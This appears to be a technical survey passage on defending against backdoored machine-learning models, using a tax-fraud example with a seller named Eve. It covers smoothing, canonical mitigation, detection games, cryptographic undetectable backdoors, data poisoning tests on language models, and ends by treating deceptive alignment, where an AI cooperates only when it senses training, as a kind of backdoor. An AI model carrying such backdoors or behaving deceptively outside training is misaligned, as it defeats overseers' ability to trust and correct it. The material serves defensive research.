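The certificate holds for every function f, including one that Eve wrote. It guarantees that small changes to x\* do not change the smoothed label, but that label may be wrong.

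Stability is still useful against the tax evasion service, where Eve's clients make small changes to their filings. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed smoothing as a defence against this type of backdoor in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. If the noise is somewhat larger than the change, a filing and its doctored version have similar noisy copies, so they usually get the same label. With the backdoor based on digital signatures, for example, noise that disturbs the bits holding the signature almost always invalidates the signature. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) states that the 2022 result applies only to models that satisfy a smoothness assumption.

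The defender must also know a bound on the size of Eve's changes. If Eve knows what noise to expect, she can design the backdoor around it, perhaps by making one large change to a single entry instead of small changes to many. Enough noise to mask a large change may also make the model useless on ordinary filings. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore advised caution and did not claim complete immunity. The same paper considers preventing backdoors with cryptographic proofs of honest training, but producing these takes the seller considerably more work than training alone, and they are much harder to arrange when the buyer also relies on the seller's expertise.

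### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

Eve can defeat smoothing without hiding anything in the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on mitigation that she can corrupt the model's answers at every input near x\*. The model then gives the answer she wants on every noisy copy of x\*, and that answer wins the vote.

In high dimensions, corrupting a ball around each favoured input barely reduces the model's accuracy. Suppose inputs are uniform over the unit ball in 100 dimensions. A ball of radius ½ has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the unit ball's volume, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Eve could surround each of 10,000 favoured taxpayers with a corrupted ball of this size, and a defender who tested the model on a billion random filings would have about a one in 10¹⁷ chance of hitting any of the corrupted balls.

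With σ = 0.04, a typical noisy copy lies about 0.4 from x\*, and about 99.97% of copies fall inside the corrupted ball. The smoothed model therefore returns Eve's label. With enough queries, the defender would even certify that label for every input within about 0.14 of x\*.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because Eve can enlarge the ball. Even a ball of radius 0.9 holds less than 0.003% of the volume. When x\* is at the centre, noisy copies land outside such a ball only if they are nearly as far from x\* as a random input would be. Their labels are then largely unrelated to x\*, unless some known rule connects them.

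The linear and polynomial mitigators do have such a rule, so they can spread their queries over the whole population. Eve can't corrupt the answers to many of these queries without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

In return, smoothing makes no assumption about the global structure of the labels. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a little noise is added, even though nobody knows a low-degree polynomial that recognises cats. The defender also needs neither clean samples nor a description of the input distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing has worked well in practice against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. A buyer who trusts the seller but worries that taxpayers will submit such inputs could reasonably use it. But smoothing can fail even when the seller is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite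 work from 2024 in which an attacker defeats it by poisoning the data of an honest training algorithm.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues developed a theory of run-time detection at about the same time as the work on mitigation. They define detection as a game between a defender and an attacker who knows the defender's method, played over a class F of yes-or-no functions.

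1. The attacker chooses the input distribution and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws an input x\* from this distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of the population.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to work out which pair it is.

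The defender also wins if the attacker can't find a valid f\*. The class F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. Suppose the class consists of models that each flag exactly one filing, and all filings are equally likely. An attacker who saw x\* first could choose f to be the model that flags x\*, and f\* to be one that flags some other random filing, which would in effect remove a genuine warning. Either way, the defender would receive a model that flags one random filing, along with a second filing that the model passes, and could only guess whether the model was f or f\*.

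When f comes first, it almost certainly passes x\*. The only model in the class that then disagrees with f on x\* is the one that flags x\*, so the defender can win nearly every time by rejecting any model that flags the filing it is given.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on d, the VC dimension of F. The best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's confidence therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε = o(1/d), meaning that ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

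The winning method relearns the function from small samples. The defender draws slightly fewer than 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. The samples have to be small because a large one would probably include inputs where f\* and f differ. A sample of this size includes one with probability at most 1/5. A predictor published by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 errs with probability at most d/m when it learns from m − 1 examples. With m near 1/(5ε), this bound is about 5dε, so the method works when dε is small.

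The attacker can nearly match this. The attacker picks d inputs that F can label in every way, gives all but one of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last. The function f labels the rare inputs at random, and f\* reverses only the label of x\*. The labels of f\* are as random as those of f, so the defender can only guess when a rare input is drawn. This happens with probability (d − 1)ε, so no method lets the defender win with probability above 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as (d − 1)ε is at most 1.

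Linear classifiers on 100 binary features have VC dimension 101. With the printed constants, the defender is guaranteed to win at least 98.5% of the time if the attacker may change the classifier's output on one input in 100,000, but can do no better than random guessing if the attacker may change it on one in 100.

### What a fast defender can do

The 1994 predictor takes exponential time in general. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class F from random samples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

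A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can look up the values of a random function. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* and the defender can accept everything. But no efficient algorithm can learn these functions. They admit that the example is contrived, and they have no natural class with the same property.

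For some classes of functions, no fast defender can succeed, even if the attacker changes the output on only one input. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, using two cryptographic tools. A *puncturable pseudorandom function* produces random-looking bits from a secret key. The key's owner can make a punctured key that gives the right bit on every input except a chosen one, where the right bit still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function.

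The attacker lets f be an obfuscated program containing the full key. To make f\*, the attacker punctures the key at x\*, writes the opposite of the correct bit for x\* into the program, and obfuscates the result. The defender can't tell f from f\*. A third program with the punctured key and the *correct* bit written in computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. This program differs from f\* only in the written bit, and the defender can't notice that difference because the correct bit looks random to anyone with only the punctured key.

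Mitigation would also fail here, because these labels have no relation that a fast corrector could use. Christiano and colleagues think the construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, and they note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger.

### Two defences for decision trees

For small decision trees, the defender can flag the trigger in about the time it takes to evaluate the tree once. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and every tree in the class has at most s leaves. The defender runs the given tree on the input, counts the distinct input variables it tests, and rejects the input if the count is at least log₂(s/δ). The proof requires ε < δ²/s².

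For s = 100 and δ = 1%, the defender rejects any filing that reaches its leaf after 14 or more different tests. At most one random filing in 10,000 reaches any particular leaf that deep, and there are at most 100 leaves, so the defender wrongly rejects at most 1% of honest filings.

The backdoored tree differs from the original on fewer than one filing in 10⁸. Any filing that matches x\* on every answer tested along x\*'s paths in the two trees gets the same two labels as x\*, so the trees disagree on all such filings. Since these filings make up less than one in 10⁸ of the population, the two paths must test at least 27 different answers between them. Because x\* was drawn at random after the original tree was fixed, its path in that tree tests at most 13 answers with probability at least 99%. In that case, its path in the backdoored tree must test at least 14, and the defender rejects.

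If Eve could choose the trigger, she could pick a fraudulent filing that the original tree catches only at the end of a long branch, and then delete that branch. The filing would reach a shallow leaf and pass the test.

The Fourier mitigator and the depth test protect decision trees under different conditions. The mitigator needs the *true labels* to be close to a shallow tree, and the resources it needs grow steeply with depth. The depth test allows long branches if the tree has few leaves, but it requires Eve's model to be a small tree that the defender can read. The mitigator accepts any sufficiently accurate function, such as a neural network. The depth test also fails against larger backdoors. In the earlier example, where the true label was the majority of three answers and Eve's pattern involved ten others, she could build a tree with 66 leaves that never tests more than 13 answers.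 Every doctored filing would pass the depth test, while the mitigator would remove the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues call the depth test *mechanistic* because it examines how the model reached its answer instead of relearning the function. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it recognises signs that it is in training. They doubt that relearning would help with deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because nothing makes the trigger random in deceptive alignment.

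Mechanistic checks may be hard to extend. One possible check is to look for logic gates that receive a combination of values that would be very unlikely on a random input. Thomas Read found a formula that this check would miss. It differs from "xₙ₋₁ and xₙ" on a single input, but on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination of values with probability at least 1/8.

### Where the two guarantees differ

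The defence game and canonical mitigation make nearly opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls.

| | Defence game | Canonical mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input? | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the population? | The attacker | Nature |
| Can true labels be noisy? | No | Yes |
| Clean samples | None: the suspect model labels all samples | Some mitigators use them |
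| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Goal | Recover the original label | Match a canonical label |

The last row makes sense even for a defender who only flags inputs, because when labels are yes or no, someone who knows that the attacker changed an answer also knows what it was before.

The first row matters most for the tax office. Eve picked the inputs on her list of friends, so the game offers no guarantee for them. The game would suit a buyer who fears that the seller will want to change the answer for a taxpayer whom neither can predict when the original model is fixed.

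### When correcting and detecting coincide

Gluch and colleagues studied how the two goals relate in a different setting. A 2025 version of their work is titled *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. In their setting, a defender trains a model honestly and publishes it, and an attacker then submits inputs designed to fool it. A detector has to flag these inputs. A mitigator can do more computation after seeing an input, then either give a new answer or flag the input.

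For classification, a defender can turn a detector into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector counts as a mitigator that repeats the published model's answer and sometimes raises a flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs it and flags any input on which its label differs from the published model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator's label is correct, a different label from the model must be wrong.

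This argument fails for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be correct. Gluch and colleagues construct a task that allows mitigation but not detection. Each question is a stage in a long calculation that nobody can speed up by working in parallel, and a correct answer to a question at stage ℓ is any stage at least √ℓ steps further on. Encryption hides the stage of many questions.

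The attacker repeatedly asks the published model a question and turns its answer into the next question. If training took S steps, then after about √S rounds the questions reach stages of the calculation that the model could not have stored, and it gives a wrong answer. It can't compute the missing steps because the construction limits it to far fewer than √S steps per answer. The questions are encrypted and the attacker holds the key, so the one the model gets wrong looks like any other to a detector. A mitigator can answer it correctly by continuing the calculation from the encrypted question for about √S steps, which is on the order of a million if training took a trillion. The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

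Gluch and colleagues stress that their defender trains the model, so their results don't directly cover a model bought from Eve. But the comparison step still works for a bought model. A tax office that has mitigated Eve's model can run both versions and look at the filings on which they disagree. In the majority example, these would be exactly the filings that match her secret pattern. This is compatible with the theorems on undetectable backdoors, where the examiner has to find a trigger without being given a doctored filing. A disagreement is only weak evidence against the seller, though, because an honest model may also differ from the mitigated one, either by mistake or because it has learned a real exception.

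## How far trained networks are from meeting the conditions

The model in the tax example is wrong on 10% of filings, which is too inaccurate for any of the mitigation theorems to apply. The Fourier mitigator tolerates the most error when the true function is a single parity (τ = 1), and even then Goldwasser and colleagues require an error rate of at most 1/144, or 0.69%, for yes-or-no labels. Direct counting raises this limit to 8.3%, still below the model's 10%.

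Rounding the coefficients would tolerate a 10% error rate if the true function had degree 1 or 2 and the labels contained little noise. But a yes-or-no function of degree 2 depends on at most four input bits, and a tax office that knew fraud depended on only four answers on a form would have little reason to buy a model.

Some trained networks are accurate enough, as error rates below 0.69% are routine on handwritten digits. The conditions on the labels and inputs are much harder to meet.

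Even for a classifier as simple as the majority vote of 101 bits, the smallest nonzero Fourier coefficient is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the theorem would allow an error rate of only about 7 × 10⁻³⁵. There are 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, so the theorem would apply only if the model made no mistakes. In this case, the algorithm can tolerate more error than the theorem allows. The coefficients of the 101 single bits and of the full set of 101 bits are each about 0.08 in absolute value, and all the others are below 0.001. A search for coefficients of about 0.08 therefore returns the same 102 subsets for any model that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. But a defender who knew this could estimate those 102 coefficients from clean samples without using Eve's model.

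Majority is a *half-space*, a rule that outputs yes on one side of a plane and no on the other. Vafa and colleagues mention half-spaces and neural networks as possible structured truths, but the 2024 theorems cover neither in general.

For real-valued labels, the difficulty is how accurate Eve's model must be. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 coordinates. Even if some score were linear in all of them, the basic linear mitigator would need the model's error on 99% of inputs to be at most one three-millionth of the error the defender will accept.

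The theorems also need uniformly distributed inputs, which is an even bigger obstacle. There are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. If ten billion people each wrote a billion digits, their images would make up about one part in 10²¹⁷ of the total. A mitigator that queried uniformly random images would in practice never query the model on a digit. Eve could therefore choose the model's outputs on static freely without reducing its accuracy on real digits. Text has the same problem, since a random string of characters is almost never a sentence.

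The defender could instead draw queries from real photographs. It would then have to turn x\* into several photographs that each look like a fresh draw from the population and whose labels together determine the label of x\*, which nobody knows how to do. A trusted network might convert each photograph into, say, 1,000 numbers on which the label depends almost linearly. But the defender could then fit an ordinary regression on these numbers with only several thousand clean labels, so again it would not need Eve.

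Goldwasser and colleagues report no experiments and describe their results as preliminary evidence that self-reducibility could eventually lead to effective mitigation for real models. They suggest two directions for closing this gap. One is to look for broader families of self-reducible truths that are common in real data. The other is to stop treating the model as a black box, either by assuming it has a certain architecture or by using its weights to find more sophisticated self-reductions.

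As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an implementation of the mitigators on a trained network. Later papers mostly cite the idea as motivation. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their own attack that future work should prioritize mitigation without detection. *ServeGuard* (2026) also moves from detection to defence, but it relies on a publicly declared monitor and a proof about the model's weights rather than on self-correction.

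### Finding self-reductions automatically

Researchers have made some progress in finding more self-reducible functions. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes Bitween, a system that searches for self-reductions by computer. The paper, which Goldwasser co-wrote, notes that experts have had to derive such relations by hand for over 40 years.

1. Draw random numbers x and r, and run the program at x, r, x + r, x − r and x·r.
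2. Form products of the outputs, up to degree 2 or 3.
3. Use a linear regression that favours few terms to find a relation among these products.
4. Round the coefficients to simple fractions and check the resulting formula with computer algebra.

From 15 random pairs, Bitween found a relation for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common component of neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

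Erata and colleagues believe this is the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid. It works because σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, and dividing e^(x + r) by eʳ gives eˣ.

On a test set of 80 functions, including logarithms, trigonometric functions and several functions used in machine learning, the basic version of Bitween found self-reductions for 43 (54%). In a second version, a language model proposes other kinds of query and uses the regression and the algebra checker as tools. With Claude Opus 4.1, this version succeeded on 80% of the functions (64 of 80). Without the tools, the same model succeeded on 64% and proposed 172 formulas that failed the check, compared with 26 with them. But the tools reduced the success rate of the smaller GPT-OSS-120B from 62% to 59%.

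These are good results for a problem that used to need an expert, but the 80 functions are all known formulas with only a few inputs. Bitween's theory also assumes that the function has the kind of self-reduction Bitween searches for, and leaves relations that hold only approximately to future work. The labels of photographs or tax filings would at best satisfy a relation approximately. A self-reduction for the sigmoid also doesn't give one for a network built from sigmoids, and mitigation needs a relation among the true labels, not among the outputs of Eve's model.

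The sigmoid formula would not be safe against Eve even for computing sigmoids. The tests drew numbers between −10 and 10, and when r is uniform over that interval, x + r is not. The formula can also magnify small errors. For x = 0 and r = 8, an error of 0.0001 in σ(x + r) can change the result from 0.5 to about 0.6.

Some tasks on sequences meet the conditions much better. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a study of transformers (the networks behind current language models), uses the task of multiplying a sequence of group elements g₁, …, gₙ, such as n shuffles of five cards. The self-reduction draws random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. In the new product, every h cancels except the first and last, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁⋯gₙ)hₙ. Multiplying by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right recovers the original product.

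The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was, so a model that is right on 90% of random sequences is right on each query with probability 90%. A majority vote over the queries then gives the correct product for every sequence. A model as accurate as Eve's tax model would be enough here. But scrambling the sequence takes about twice as many multiplications as computing the product directly, so the defender has no use for the model. The reduction is useful in the paper because the scrambling can be done in parallel, while computing the product directly seems to need many successive steps.

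Assuming a weaker attacker also makes more functions correctable. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) allows the wrong answers to be anything but assumes they occur on random inputs. This is a reasonable model of faulty hardware, but it doesn't help against a seller who chooses which taxpayers get wrong answers.

### Randomized queries in practice

Some defences for ordinary networks randomize their queries, but they stay close to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite two as practical successes against adversarial examples. Cao and Gong's region-based classification (2017) takes a vote among points sampled around the input, and Liu and colleagues' random self-ensemble (2018) adds random noise inside the network and combines the predictions. Both can run on image classifiers without assuming that labels are linear or inputs are uniformly distributed.

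Neither has a guarantee comparable to canonical mitigation, and Eve can design a backdoor around the noise, as she can with smoothing.

For language models, the natural counterpart is to rephrase a prompt several times and compare the answers. This would probably disrupt a trigger that depends on exact wording, such as the address quirk in the tax example. It would not affect a backdoor that favours a named taxpayer, because every faithful paraphrase keeps the name.

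### When a defender can learn the trigger

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn what triggers one common kind of backdoor. The result does not cover detecting whether a model has a backdoor. An attacker *poisons* a model by adding training examples that teach it to misbehave whenever the input satisfies a secret rule. Kaneko's theorem covers attacks in which the rule affects training only through the labels of these examples.

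If training on the attacker's labelled examples produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn it too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by training on labelled examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because it affects the model only through the labels.

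Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy case, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard case, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the sequence was a trigger if the sum of the results, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's poisoned models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy in the easy case, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples.

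The results were similar for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was within two percentage points of it for each attack.

The defender needs a source of labelled triggers. With only 100 on each side, the defender's accuracy was between 51% and 59% in the easy case. A tax office that had caught a few dozen doctored filings would be in a similar position. Kaneko also generated examples with an existing tool that searches a poisoned model for likely triggers. The method worked well when the trigger combined one or two secret strings, and it needed somewhat more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

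The accuracy figures also come from test sets in which half the inputs are triggers. If only one input in 1,000 is a trigger, a rule that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary inputs raises about 100 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

The theorem applies to a company that trains its own model on data from the internet, some of which an outsider has poisoned. It does not apply to a seller like Eve, who can edit the weights or rig the random numbers used in training. The cryptographic backdoors of 2022 use these methods, so a collection of doctored filings doesn't help against the one based on signatures.

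Kaneko describes oblivious defence as the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative triggers, which is a fair description of its purpose. But no mitigator exists for the language models in these experiments, so such a defender can't yet use one.

### Is natural language random self-reducible?

Vafa's MIT lecture of April 2026 ended with several open questions. Vafa and colleagues ask which structure is necessary for mitigation, how well mitigation can work in practice, whether one can combine it with randomized smoothing, and whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful way.

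A defender could combine a mitigator with smoothing by spreading queries over the whole population, as the mitigator already does, and replacing each answer with a vote or an average over noisy copies of that query. This might remove errors scattered over isolated points, making Eve's model more accurate before the correction starts. It would not stop the attack on the linear mitigator in which Eve adds an error that changes steadily with distance from x\*, because averaging over nearby points hardly changes that error.

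The question is harder even to state for language. Self-reducibility would require a procedure that turns a given prompt into several others, each of which looks like a random prompt from the population, and then recovers the original answer from theirs. Paraphrasing fails because a paraphrase of a question about an obscure tax rule is still about that rule. Eve could corrupt the answers to every prompt on the subject while barely lowering average accuracy. Breaking the question into smaller ones usually fails for the same reason.

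Some problems that people pose in words, such as multiplying two numbers modulo a third, are self-reducible, but this is because of the arithmetic rather than the language. A weaker property might be enough in other cases, since mitigation only requires that no prompt be much more likely as a query than it is in the population. It is unknown whether any useful part of language has even this weaker property.

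### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues compare a deceptively aligned system to a backdoored copy of one that behaves well everywhere, with any sign that training is over as the trigger. No person planted the backdoor, so the training process takes the attacker's role.

Canonical mitigation fits this analogy better than their own defence game does, because its guarantee covers every input, not only a randomly chosen trigger. The guarantee also holds for any sufficiently accurate function, whether it came from a criminal or an ordinary training run.

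A mitigator's method of querying the system would also be useful here, because each query, taken alone, looks like a typical input from the population. If that population matches the training data, no single query contains a sign that training is over, and the system answers as it did in training. The mitigator then computes the answer to the original question from these answers. Developers would not have to identify the system's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably.

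The method needs a task whose correct answers have a suitable structure. Planning experiments may lack this structure, since there is no known way to derive a good plan for one experiment from plans for random other experiments, and many different plans may be equally good. The method also needs low average error, which the developer can measure only with trustworthy labels. For work that people find hard to judge, labels may be scarce or wrong, and a flaw shared by all of them would carry over to the canonical model.

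All self-correction also requires the system to behave as a fixed function, so it must not remember earlier queries. A developer could ensure this by restarting the system for every query, but an agent that works on a task for days depends on its memory.

The analogy therefore holds best for narrow computations with exact answers, such as multiplying matrices over a finite field. A developer could correct such answers even if the system producing them were deceptive. But deceptive alignment is mostly a worry for open-ended work, where no such correction is known.
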